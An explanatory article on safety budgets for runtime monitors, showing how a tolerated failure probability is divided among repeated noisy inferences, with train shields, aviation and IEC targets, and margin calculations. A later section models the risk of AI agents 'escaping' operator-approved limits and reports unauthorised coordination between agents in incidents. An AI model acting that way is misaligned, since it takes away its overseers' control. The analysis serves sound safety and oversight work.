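# Safety budgets for runtime monitors: dividing a tolerated probability of failure among repeated inferences

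## Runtime monitors that learn, and why their errors accumulate

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and steps in when the system is at risk of violating a safety condition. Engineers add one to a controller they do not fully trust, such as a neural network that learned to drive a train by trial and error. The monitor is usually small. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists simplicity among a monitor's key characteristics because it makes high reliability achievable. In one of the paper's examples, a mobile robot in a factory must not hit anyone, so the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects.

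A rule like that needs numbers, such as how quickly the robot can slow down, and some of them may be unknown until the system is running. A monitor can then estimate them from sensor readings and become less strict as the estimates improve. Because sensors are noisy, each estimate has some chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, and a monitor that runs ten times a second may make many estimates. A safety budget limits the sum of those chances. The designer fixes the total probability of failure tolerable over some period, and every conclusion the monitor draws from noisy data uses up part of it.

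### A train that has to stop

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. In each control cycle, the system measures the train's position and speed, the controller proposes an action, and the resulting action stays in force until the next cycle begins, at most T seconds later. In the simplest version, the train can only accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B.

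Between the controller and the train sits a shield, which is a runtime monitor that checks each proposed action and replaces those it cannot show to be safe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement post-shielding. (In the alternative, pre-shielding, the controller receives a list of safe actions and chooses among them.) The train's shield always lets braking through. It lets acceleration through only under a condition, the guard, which comes from a simple thought experiment: suppose the train accelerates for one full cycle and then brakes as hard as it can. Does it still stop in time? With x for the position, v for the speed and e for the point the train must not pass, the guard is

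x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms in T and T² give the distance the train covers during the cycle, and the last term is the distance it needs to stop from its speed at the end of the cycle. If the inequality fails, the shield discards the proposal and applies full braking. Full braking is the fallback, an action whose safety requires no new information.

One of the paper's experiments uses a train at 30 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s², with cycles of one second. If it accelerates for one cycle on flat track, it covers 32 m, reaches 34 m/s and needs another 144.5 m to stop. So the guard permits acceleration when at least 176.5 m of track remain.

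### What the worst case costs

The track now has hills that nobody has surveyed. The slope adds an unknown term f(x) to the train's acceleration, positive when the track runs downhill. The designer knows that f(x) never exceeds a value F and changes by at most k per metre of track. In the experiment F is 3 m/s², which corresponds to a descent of roughly one in three, far steeper than an ordinary railway.

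A designer who knows only F must plan for that descent everywhere, so brakes rated at 4 m/s² guarantee a deceleration of only 1 m/s². With that value in the guard, the train might cover 33.5 m during the cycle, reach 37 m/s and need 684.5 m to stop. The shield therefore blocks acceleration unless 718 m remain, about four times the distance for flat track. On gentle terrain nearly all of the extra distance is unnecessary, and the shield will brake a train that could safely have gone faster.

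Measurements allow a less conservative guard. At every cycle the train can take a noisy reading of its acceleration, and hence of f at its current position. Suppose the readings support an upper bound of 0.5 m/s² on f there. The slope ahead may be worse, but f can rise at a rate of at most k, which is 0.0025 m/s² per metre in the experiment. Over 718 m, the most the train could need, f can rise by about 1.8, to 2.3 m/s². The brakes now guarantee 1.7 m/s² instead of 1, and the guard permits acceleration whenever at least 435 m remain.

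The bound also weakens as the train moves. After another 100 m, the old bound of 0.5 supports only a bound of 0.75 at the new position, and eventually the supported bound is no better than F. To keep the shield permissive, the train has to keep measuring and the monitor has to keep inferring. Inference here means drawing a bound on an unknown quantity from noisy measurements at run time. A single good estimate at the start might be enough for a quantity that never changes, such as a constant fault in the throttle, but it would not be enough for a track like this one.

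Feng and colleagues trained simulated train controllers with an adaptive shield, with a shield that kept its worst-case bounds, and with no shield. A train earned 10 points for stopping in the right place, lost 10 for overshooting, and lost a small amount for each step on the way. On a fixed track, the average test score was 7.0 with the adaptive shield and 5.5 with the worst-case one. When the track changed each episode, the scores were 9.1 and 5.8. The unshielded controllers scored somewhat higher, 8.3 on the fixed track, but they crashed about 111 times during training, while the shielded ones never crashed. These are averages over three training runs, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

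In another of their case studies, a robot has to find a bridge across a river at night with a lamp that reaches only a few metres. Under the worst-case shield it never crossed, because the bridge's position was always too uncertain. Ferreira and colleagues describe the same problem in road vehicles, where an emergency brake that stops the car for every object it senses is too conservative to be very useful.

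### What the designer proves and what is left to chance

Feng and colleagues complete most of the safety argument before the train moves. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems in which a program makes decisions at intervals while differential equations govern the motion in between. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and stays true through every control cycle whichever permitted action the controller picks. On flat track the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. The designer also has to show that at least one permitted action always exists and that better knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Proof software handled 27 of the 32 statements required by the four case studies automatically or with trivial guidance. The proof involves no probability,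 but it guarantees that the train stops in time only if f(x) really is below the bound in use. Whether it is depends on the noise in the readings, so statistics can only guarantee that the bound is wrong with probability at most ε. The designer can make ε as small as she likes, but a smaller ε requires a wider margin on the estimate.

### Three different errors

Three things can go wrong with a train that has this kind of shield, and only one involves the budget.

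The controller can propose a bad action, such as accelerating with 100 m to go, and the shield exists to catch this error. As long as the model and the current bounds are right, how often the controller does this, whether once a year or in every cycle, doesn't affect safety, so the designer doesn't need to estimate it.

The monitor's inference can be wrong even when every component works as designed. For example, if the readings all happen to err in the same direction, the monitor may infer a bound of 0.5 m/s² when the true value is 2 m/s². The guard may then permit an acceleration that it should have blocked. A false bound does not always lead to an accident, because the train may be kilometres from its stopping point, so the chance of a false bound is a conservative estimate of the chance of a crash.

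Finally, the model behind the monitor can be wrong. Wet leaves may reduce braking below B, or the sensor may have a constant bias that the noise model does not include. The guarantee from Feng and colleagues holds only for what they call compatible environments, where motion matches the model's equations and measurements match the declared noise. Könighofer and colleagues make the same reservation about shields in general, since a shield will not keep the system out of a state that is wrongly classed as harmless in the model.

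The position and speed the guard uses are also part of the model, and in a modern vehicle they may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. Other monitors check those networks, but Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) conclude in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that no single monitor covers every kind of error.

A safety budget covers only errors of inference. A budget of one in a million does not include the chance that the brakes are weaker than the designer believes, which may well be the larger worry in many real systems.

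### Small chances over many cycles

Suppose the monitor draws one inference per cycle, and each inference has at most a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a false bound. At ten cycles per second, the monitor draws 36,000 inferences in an hour, and the passengers' safety depends on the probability that at least one of those inferences is wrong.

Under the union bound, the simplest tool for this, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 36,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.6%. If the errors were independent, the exact figure would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 3.5%. The union bound is slightly higher because it counts a run with two errors twice.

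That small loss is worth accepting because independence is hard to defend for a moving train. A bound that is too optimistic in one cycle changes the train's next speed, and therefore where it takes later measurements. The union bound holds however the errors depend on each other, but it becomes crude when the total is large. After ten hours it gives 36%, compared with 30% for independent errors. After about 28 hours it reaches 100% and is uninformative, while the chance under independence is still 63%. Either way, the risk keeps growing as long as the train runs and the monitor keeps making inferences with a fixed chance of error. Könighofer and colleagues remark that an event with a tiny probability at every moment will happen eventually, given enough time.

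A limit on the risk at each step does not amount to a limit on the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a toy problem of four steps. At each step the agent can choose a safe action or one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the total probability of disaster must stay at or below 0.1. The agent may therefore take the risky action only once. But a shield that checks at each step only whether the requirement can still be met from that point on will allow the risky action every time, because it ignores past risks that did not end in disaster. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

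In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study the problem for Markov decision processes, the standard models of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. They find that whether a shield can allow an action may depend on what has happened so far, and they prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total probability of failure and leave every safe way of behaving unchanged. In both papers the risk comes from what happens after an action, whereas the train's risk comes from the monitor's inferences from its readings, but in either case something has to keep track of the risk already taken.

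### A budget for being wrong

The safety budget is that record. Before the run starts, the designer sets the probability of failure she will tolerate for the whole run; Feng and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ as a typical value. Each time the monitor draws an inference with error probability ε, it subtracts a charge of ε from the remaining budget. When the remainder is too small for the next charge, the monitor skips that inference and continues with the bounds it can still justify. Feng and colleagues prove that, if the environment is compatible, a train under such a shield stays safe throughout the run with probability at least one minus the initial budget.

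Feng and colleagues' budget is a probability that only decreases, but other authors use "budget" for different quantities. The shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks accumulated safety cost, meaning harm or near-harm that the system's actions have already caused, and becomes stricter as that cost grows. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) defines its "risk budget" as a long-run average of how often predictions miss, giving more weight to misses with worse consequences. A system can stay within this kind of budget and still make errors indefinitely at a steady rate.

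Feng and colleagues presented the work in October 2025 at OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages. Their accounting rests on the union bound, an elementary and much older result. The part they describe as having, to their knowledge, no equivalent in the literature is an agent that learns to manage its own safety budget. In their framework, an inference policy decides when to infer, from which measurements, and how much of the budget each inference uses. This policy can be a neural network that trains alongside the controller. A badly trained policy may waste the budget on measurements that hardly improve the bounds, making the train run slower than necessary, but it cannot make the monitor exceed the budget the designer set.

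## Setting the total: which failure, over what period

A safety budget such as the 10⁻⁶ per run that Feng and colleagues consider typical means little until the designer has decided what counts as a failure and how long a run lasts. For any one kind of failure that would bring down an airliner, US aviation guidance accepts a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A budget of 10⁻⁶ per run is a thousand times looser than that if a run is a one-hour trip, but about 260 times stricter if a run is thirty years of continuous service, or about 263,000 hours.

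### What counts as a failure

At least three events on the train could count as the failure: the monitor accepts a false bound on the slope, the train passes its stopping point, or someone gets hurt. Counting false bounds is the strictest choice, because a false bound can occur without an overshoot, and an overshoot can occur without an injury.

By counting every false bound as a failure, the designer avoids having to predict what the controller will do. If only one false bound in a hundred led to an overshoot, she could allow a hundred times as many, but that fraction depends on the controller, which she does not trust. A controller that has learned to drive fast will accelerate whenever the guard permits it, so false bounds may lead to overshoots far more often near a station than on the open line.

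### Totals and rates

Most official targets are rates, given as probabilities of failure per hour, whereas a budget is a total for a stated period. The designer converts a rate to a total by multiplying it by the number of hours in the period, which, by the union bound, never underestimates the probability of a failure in that period. The table shows what two constant rates amount to over different periods for a monitor that runs ten times a second.

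| Period | At 10⁻⁶ per hour | At 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One control cycle | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One year of continuous running | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| Thirty years of continuous running | 23% (26% by the union bound) | 0.03% |

A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour adds up to nearly a one-in-four chance of failure over thirty years. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the long-run total is small, but a monitor that infers in every cycle must keep its error probability to only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per inference.

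### Official targets and what they count

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes acceptable ways to show that a large aircraft's systems are safe enough. The more severe the effect of a failure condition, the rarer it has to be. A "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" condition, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. These limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept up to three times the stated figure for hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

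The target applies to each failure condition separately, and the calculation has to include every combination of failures and events that can produce the condition. The engineer calculates the probability for a flight of average length and divides it by the length in hours. For a condition that matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA has her divide the probability for the whole flight by one hour instead, because a long cruise would otherwise make a dangerous landing system look safe.

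Averaging risk over time can mislead on the railway too. On a four-hour trip with a single stop at the end, the bounds on the slope matter mainly in the last few minutes. If the designer averages the risk over all four hours, it looks four times smaller than on a one-hour trip that ends the same way. For a train like this, a budget per stop describes the danger better than a rate per hour.

In addition to the numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. It also does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

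IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems outside aviation. Its second edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third in early 2027. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with targets that depend on how often the safety function is needed. If it is needed at most once a year, the target is a probability of failing when needed; Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, lists the values in the middle column below. If it is needed more often or continuously, the target is a number of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave it unable to do its job.

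| Level | Low demand, failures per demand | High or continuous demand, failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shield that checks an action in every control cycle belongs in the right-hand column. A monitor that intervenes a few times a year is harder to place. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, note that IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, permits either measure for high-demand functions and gives no guidance on which to choose.

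For road vehicles, ISO 26262 sets a target failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for its most demanding level, ASIL D, and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for the two levels beneath it. These figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out.

None of these targets was written with inference error in mind. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains that safety standards set no probability targets for software because software fails systematically, always producing the same output from the same input and state. The FAA's circular defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended, and an error as a mistake by the crew, the maintenance staff or the developers. A monitor that draws a false bound from an unlucky run of readings is working as its developers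 intended, so it seems to fit neither definition. The danger to passengers is the same whether or not the definitions cover it, so the designer has to include inference error in a total that the standards allocate to other causes.

### Why inference gets only a share

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from dividing a budget. According to the FAA's history of the number, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to add up the probabilities was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

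Under IEC 61508, the engineer also adds up the failure rates of all the components in a safety function, from sensor to brake, and the total must stay within the limit for the whole function, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. Suppose the train's shield must meet the upper limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the designer reserves nine tenths of that for the brakes, the sensors and the computer. The budget for inference is then 10⁻⁹ per hour, or the 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cycle in the first table.

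Machine-learned components add more terms to the sum. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises stop signs on German roads. They want 99.99% confidence that the network misses a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. If testing were the only concern, the network would have to miss fewer than 149 stop signs in a test on 100,000 stop-sign images.

The car may also leave the conditions for which its developers tested it, for instance by crossing into France. Nobody can test the network on everything it might meet there, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails outside those conditions. If the car is outside them 0.05% of the time, these assumed failures use up a quarter of the 0.2% target, and the developers have to show a miss rate of about 0.15% in testing.

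Runtime checks recover some of this. In the example, an additional check catches 85 of 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at the required confidence and raises the allowed miss rate to 0.21%. A GPS check that detects nearly every border crossing raises it further, to 0.25%, assuming border crossings make up half of the out-of-scope cases. But human annotators sometimes mislabel test images. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each of those errors might hide a miss, the allowed miss rate falls to 0.15%.

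Most of these figures are invented for illustration, but they show that a larger share for one term leaves less for the others. Kläs and colleagues give the combined result the same 99.99% confidence as its parts. This is slightly more than the parts justify, because the test result and the detection rate are separate statistical bounds and either can be wrong. By the union bound, the chance that both hold is at least 99.98%, and each further statistical estimate in the sum lowers that minimum. To keep 99.99% overall, the engineer would need higher confidence in each bound.

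The probability of leaving the intended conditions is the most troubling term for a safety budget. According to Kläs and colleagues, engineers can rarely derive it from statistics alone and have to ask experts for a pessimistic estimate. An expert might defend an estimate of 0.05%. For the train, the expert would have to claim that the slope limits, the braking rate and the noise model all hold except for less than one hour in a hundred million, and it is hard to see what experience could support that. A designer who divides 10⁻⁸ per hour between inference and all other sources of failure may find that the other sources already exceed the total.

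### Budgets that renew with every trip

In reinforcement learning, training and testing proceed in episodes, such as one trip to one stopping point, so it is natural to give the monitor a new budget, with its own guarantee, for each episode. If the budget per episode is β, the union bound limits the total probability of failure over N episodes to at most N × β. Because this limit grows with N, renewing the budget fixes a rate of failure per episode rather than a total over all episodes.

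A train that makes 20 trips a day makes 7,300 in a year. With a budget of 10⁻⁶ per trip, its risk of at least one false bound is at most 0.73% over a year and 22% over thirty years. An operator with a hundred such trains should expect at most 0.73 trips with a false bound per year. To limit the total risk for one train to 1% over thirty years, the operator must reduce the budget per trip to 4.6 × 10⁻⁸.

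The definition of an episode matters as much as β. If the designer renews the budget at every station instead of at the end of the line, a train with ten stops gets ten times the budget for the same journey, even though the guarantee for each episode looks the same. A claim about a budget per episode is therefore incomplete without a limit on the number of episodes.

Renewing the budget for each trip also affects which bounds the monitor can reuse. Suppose the train runs on the same track every day and the monitor keeps yesterday's bounds on the slope. This is reasonable because the slope has not changed, but a bound that was false yesterday is still false today. On the hundredth day, the train may rely on bounds from a hundred separate budgets, and the chance that at least one of them is false can be as high as 100β. The thirty-year total is unaffected because it already counts each inference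 once, but today's trip is no longer guaranteed to be safe with probability at least 1 − β. To keep that guarantee, the monitor has to discard its old bounds at the start of each trip, or the designer has to count their failure probabilities against today's budget as well.

### How long a system may run

Sometimes the designer knows the risk per step and wants to know how many steps she can permit. Let h be the hazard, the probability that the system fails at a given step if it has not failed before. If h is constant, the system survives K steps with probability (1 − h)ᴷ. To keep the total probability of failure at or below ε, this has to be at least 1 − ε, and taking logarithms gives

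K = ln(1 − ε) / ln(1 − h),

rounded down to a whole number. With a tolerance of 1% and a hazard of 10⁻⁴, the limit is 100 steps, or ten seconds for a monitor that runs ten times a second. The union bound gives the same answer with less work, since ε/h is also 100. The two differ only for large tolerances: at 50% the formula permits 6,931 steps and the union bound 5,000. If the hazard varies but never exceeds h, the formula is still safe to use and merely errs on the side of caution.

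A run can also end without a failure, and then the remaining steps carry no risk. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, works this out for AI agents, programs that pursue a task through a series of actions. On each attempt the agent may complete the task, stop safely, or "escape", meaning that it causes an effect outside the limits its operator approved. Otherwise it tries again. If e is the chance of escape per attempt and h is now the chance that the run ends in any way at all, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

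F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

This probability never exceeds e/h, the share of endings that are escapes, however long the agent continues. If the tolerance ε is at least e/h, the number of attempts needs no limit. Otherwise the limit is ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), again rounded down.

With the earlier values of a 1% tolerance and a 10⁻⁴ chance of escape per attempt, the limit is 100 attempts. It rises only to 138 if the agent also has a 0.49% chance per attempt of finishing or stopping safely, but disappears if that chance is 0.99%. Teaching an agent to stop when a task is impossible can therefore matter as much as making each attempt safer. Over a short run, the risk depends on how likely escapes and safe endings are per attempt, as well as on the ratio between them. In one of Bouke's examples, escape and completion are equally likely. Ten attempts lead to an escape about 9% of the time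 if both outcomes have a 1% chance per attempt, and 45% of the time if both have a 10% chance.

Bouke also splits e into two factors, the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and the chance that the attempt succeeds, so halving either one halves e. A shield with a safety budget limits only the second factor.

Bouke describes the limit on attempts as conditional on the model, not as a guarantee. An agent that knows how many attempts it has left may behave differently near the end, so a hazard measured with a limit of 50 attempts may be wrong for a limit of 500. There is little published data to check this against. Of the 102 safety evaluations of AI agents that Bouke examined, none reported everything needed to estimate these hazards, and 79 counted running out of attempts as an ordinary failure.

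### Testing the constant hazard on AI agents

Published figures on how often agents complete long tasks allow a rough test of the simpler formula. Failing to finish a task is not usually dangerous, but the mathematics is the same. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of work, the task length it completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the length it completes 50% of the time, regardless of how good the agent is.

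METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates both lengths by the time a skilled person would need. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the estimates are 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%, a ratio of at most 0.19. Given the 80% figure, a constant hazard would put the 50% length at about 9 hours 40 minutes. A constant hazard therefore fits these figures poorly, though the size of the gap is uncertain because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

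A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to cause such a gap. Suppose the agent's failure rate is 0.2 per hour of work on the hard half of the tasks and 0.005 per hour on the easy half. Within each half, the hazard is constant and the ratio is 0.32. Across both halves together, success falls to 80% at about 2.5 hours and to 50% at about 13.6 hours, a ratio of 0.18. The average hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all of the early failures are on hard tasks, while most of the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

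Differences of this size between tasks occur in practice. Bouke calculates from figures that developers published about recent incidents that unauthorised coordination between agents was about 47 times as frequent on tasks the agents never solved as on tasks they solved. Some of this difference may reflect longer exposure, since an agent that cannot finish keeps trying. Besides mixed difficulty, the hazard may also fall because an agent that has got through the first hours of a task has settled on an approach that works.

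For a designer with a low tolerance, the error overstates how long the agent can safely work. In the mixed example, fitting a constant hazard to the 50% length of 13.6 hours gives about 12 minutes of work before the chance of failure reaches 1%. The true figure is about 6 minutes, and on the hard tasks alone it is 3 minutes. A hazard estimated from long tasks that fail half the time is therefore a poor basis for a small budget. If the designer cannot tell in advance which kind of task the agent will face, she has to use the hazard of the hard ones.

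## What one inference buys and what it costs

Each inference uses up ε of the tolerated probability of failure and gives the train's monitor an upper bound on f, the slope term, at the train's current position. The bound helps only if it is lower than the one the monitor already has. How low it is depends on ε, the sensor noise, the number of readings, and how far back on the track the train took them. The size of ε usually matters much less than the other factors, which is why very small budgets are workable.

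### A bound from one reading

Suppose the train took a reading ωᵢ at position xᵢ and is now at x. The reading differs from the true value by a random error ηᵢ, so f(xᵢ) = ωᵢ + ηᵢ. A positive ηᵢ means the reading was too low, which is the dangerous direction. Since then, f can have risen by at most k per metre, and therefore

f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ.

The monitor knows every term on the right except the error. In their main example, Feng and colleagues assume that errors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a known standard deviation σ. Let z(ε) be the number of standard deviations that such an error exceeds with probability ε. (In terms of the error function, z(ε) = √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − 2ε).) Putting σ · z(ε) in place of ηᵢ gives the bound

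b = ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + σ · z(ε).

The first term is the estimate, the second is the drift and the third is the margin. The bound can be false only if the error exceeds the margin, which happens with probability ε, so the inference uses ε of the safety budget.

For example, take a sensor with σ = 0.05 m/s² and a reading of 0.17 m/s² taken 20 m back, on the track where k is 0.0025. The drift is 0.05 m/s² and the margin for a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ is 0.28 m/s², so the bound is 0.17 + 0.05 + 0.28 = 0.5 m/s². This is the bound that earlier cut the track needed for acceleration from 718 m to 435 m.

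A larger charge would narrow the margin but do nothing about the drift, which involves no probability.

### Averaging several readings

With n readings, the monitor can take a weighted average. Each reading gets a weight λᵢ of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. Since f(x) is at most ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ for every reading, it is also at most the weighted average of all n expressions. The errors partly cancel. If they are independent of each other, and the monitor chooses the weights without looking at the values of the readings, the averaged error is again Gaussian, with standard deviation σ√(Σλᵢ²). The bound becomes

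b = Σλᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σ · z(ε) · √(Σλᵢ²).

With equal weights of 1/n, the square root comes to 1/√n. Four readings therefore halve the margin, and a hundred divide it by ten.

An inference from the average of several readings uses one share of the failure budget, however many readings are averaged. The monitor could instead make twenty separate inferences, each allowed a twentieth of that failure probability, and keep the lowest bound. With a total allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and no drift, that bound would on average lie about 4.2σ above the true value, compared with 1.25σ for the bound from the average of all twenty readings.

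### The AGGREGATE construct

The designer does not have to program this formula. In the language that Feng and colleagues built for describing shields, she writes a single line, in which f̄ stands for the upper bound on f(x):

f̄ := AGGREGATE i : ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| AND ηᵢ

The part before AND is the observable part, which the monitor can calculate from its records. The part after AND is the noise. A compiler uses this line to generate a statement for the designer to prove, which is that the two parts together are at least f(x) for every reading i. This is the first inequality above, and proving it requires no probability.

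At run time, the inference policy supplies the charge ε and the weights. The system averages the observable parts using these weights, then computes a margin that the averaged noise exceeds with probability at most ε. It builds the whole formula with the readings as symbols and fills in their values afterwards, so the policy cannot favour readings based on their values. In one of the paper's illustrations, the policy puts weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on two readings at a charge of 10⁻⁸. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is then 0.76 and the margin is 4.3σ, which the policy can compute without either reading's value.

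The construct also handles unknowns that a single reading can't reveal. In another of the train models, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, with θ and φ constant but unknown. Dividing the change in measured acceleration between two readings by the change in command gives an estimate of θ. The observable part is (ωⱼ − ωᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ), and the noise part is (ηⱼ − ηᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ). Two commands 1 m/s² apart give a noise of 1.41σ. If the train can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s², full braking and full acceleration are 8 m/s² apart, which reduces the noise to 0.18σ. A controller that varies its commands widely therefore makes each inference about θ more informative for the same allowed probability of failure.

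For the robot that looks for a bridge at night, the noise grows in proportion to its distance from the river, so the noise in reading i is |xᵢ| · ηᵢ. Averaging readings with equal weights can then make the estimate worse. The average of a reading from 4 m and one from 1 m has a noise of 2.06σ, about twice that of the near reading alone. The best weights, 1/17 for the far reading and 16/17 for the near one, reduce the noise by only 3% compared with the near reading alone.

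### Margin against charge

The table gives the Gaussian margin for equally weighted readings, in multiples of the sensor's standard deviation. The last row corresponds roughly to the failure probability allowed per inference for a monitor that infers ten times a second with a budget of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Charge | One reading | Mean of 20 | Mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.72σ | 0.83σ | 0.37σ |
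| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ | 1.06σ | 0.48σ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.61σ | 1.25σ | 0.56σ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.36σ | 1.42σ | 0.64σ |
| 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.52σ | 1.68σ | 0.75σ |

Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰ the charge shrinks by a factor of ten thousand, yet the margin widens by only a third. This is because the chance that a Gaussian error exceeds z standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so z grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/ε. Averaging has a far larger effect. To halve the margin of a single reading at 10⁻⁸, the monitor can average four readings, or it can raise the charge to 0.0025, which is 250,000 times as much. (All of this assumes that the errors stay Gaussian more than five standard deviations out, which is hard to check.)

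On the same hilly track, consider the case where a sensor with σ = 0.1 m/s² reads exactly zero at the train's current position. One inference from that reading reduces the distance needed for acceleration from 718 m to 429 m if the inference is allowed a 10⁻⁶ probability of being wrong, or to 470 m if it is allowed 10⁻¹⁰. Making the inference ten thousand times less likely to be wrong therefore adds 41 m. Even if f were known perfectly at the train's position, the train would still need 344 m, because the slope ahead may be worse.

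### How many readings to average

Using more readings narrows the margin but increases the drift, because the additional readings come from further back. At 30 m/s with one reading a second, the latest reading is from the train's current position, the one before it is from 30 m back, and so on. An equally weighted average of n readings then has a drift of 15k(n − 1) and, if the inference is allotted a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, a margin of 5.61σ/√n.

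Feng and colleagues tried two combinations of track and sensor, and in both the designer knows that f never exceeds 2.5 m/s². The first has a poor sensor, with σ = 1 m/s², and a slope that changes very gradually, with k = 10⁻⁵. One reading gives a margin of 5.6 m/s², so the bound is worse than the designer's original 2.5 unless the reading is below −3.1. Twenty readings reduce the margin to 1.25 and add only 0.003 of drift, for a total of about 1.26.

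The second combination has an excellent sensor (σ = 0.001) and a slope that changes quickly (k = 0.002). One reading gives a margin of less than 0.006. Averaging twenty readings would reduce the margin to 0.001 but add 0.57 of drift, about a hundred times the single-reading margin. The simulated trains' scores followed the same pattern, with large batches better for the first combination and single readings better for the second.

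For tracks and sensors between these extremes, minimising the sum of drift and margin gives a best batch size of about

n = (σ · z(ε) / 30k)^(2/3).

For the first combination, the best batch size is about 700 readings, but a trip lasts at most 100 cycles, so the monitor should average all its readings. For the second, the best batch size is below one, so the monitor should use only the latest reading. With σ = 0.1 and k = 0.0025, as in the example in metres, the best batch size is four. Drift and margin then total 0.39 m/s², compared with 0.56 m/s² for one reading and 0.84 m/s² for twenty. If the readings average zero, the shield needs 411 m of track with four readings, 450 m with one and 534 m with twenty.

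Unequal weights do slightly better. The best ones decline linearly with distance, here from 33% on the latest reading to 27, 20, 13 and 7%. They reduce the total from 0.39 to 0.38, so in this case a simple rule for the batch size is nearly as good as careful weighting.

A poor choice of batch wastes budget as well as readings. In the algorithm Feng and colleagues use, the monitor deducts an inference's share of the budget before it calculates the bound, and does not restore that share if the result is no improvement. With the poor sensor, a policy that inferred from every reading separately would use its budget on bounds that are nearly always worse than the known limit of 2.5. But the drift and the margin do not depend on the readings' values, so the policy can calculate both beforehand and skip an inference that has little chance of helping.

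### When the noise is not Gaussian

Feng and colleagues used a sensor with errors uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s² in their fixed-track experiment, the Sisyphean Train. They had no exact formula for the margin on a weighted average of uniform errors, so they used two general inequalities, which hold for many kinds of noise but give wider margins.

Chebyshev's inequality needs only a mean and a standard deviation. The chance that a variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/c². Setting 1/c² equal to ε gives c = 1/√ε, so the margin for the mean of n readings is σ/√(nε). The version for errors in one direction gives almost the same margin when ε is small.

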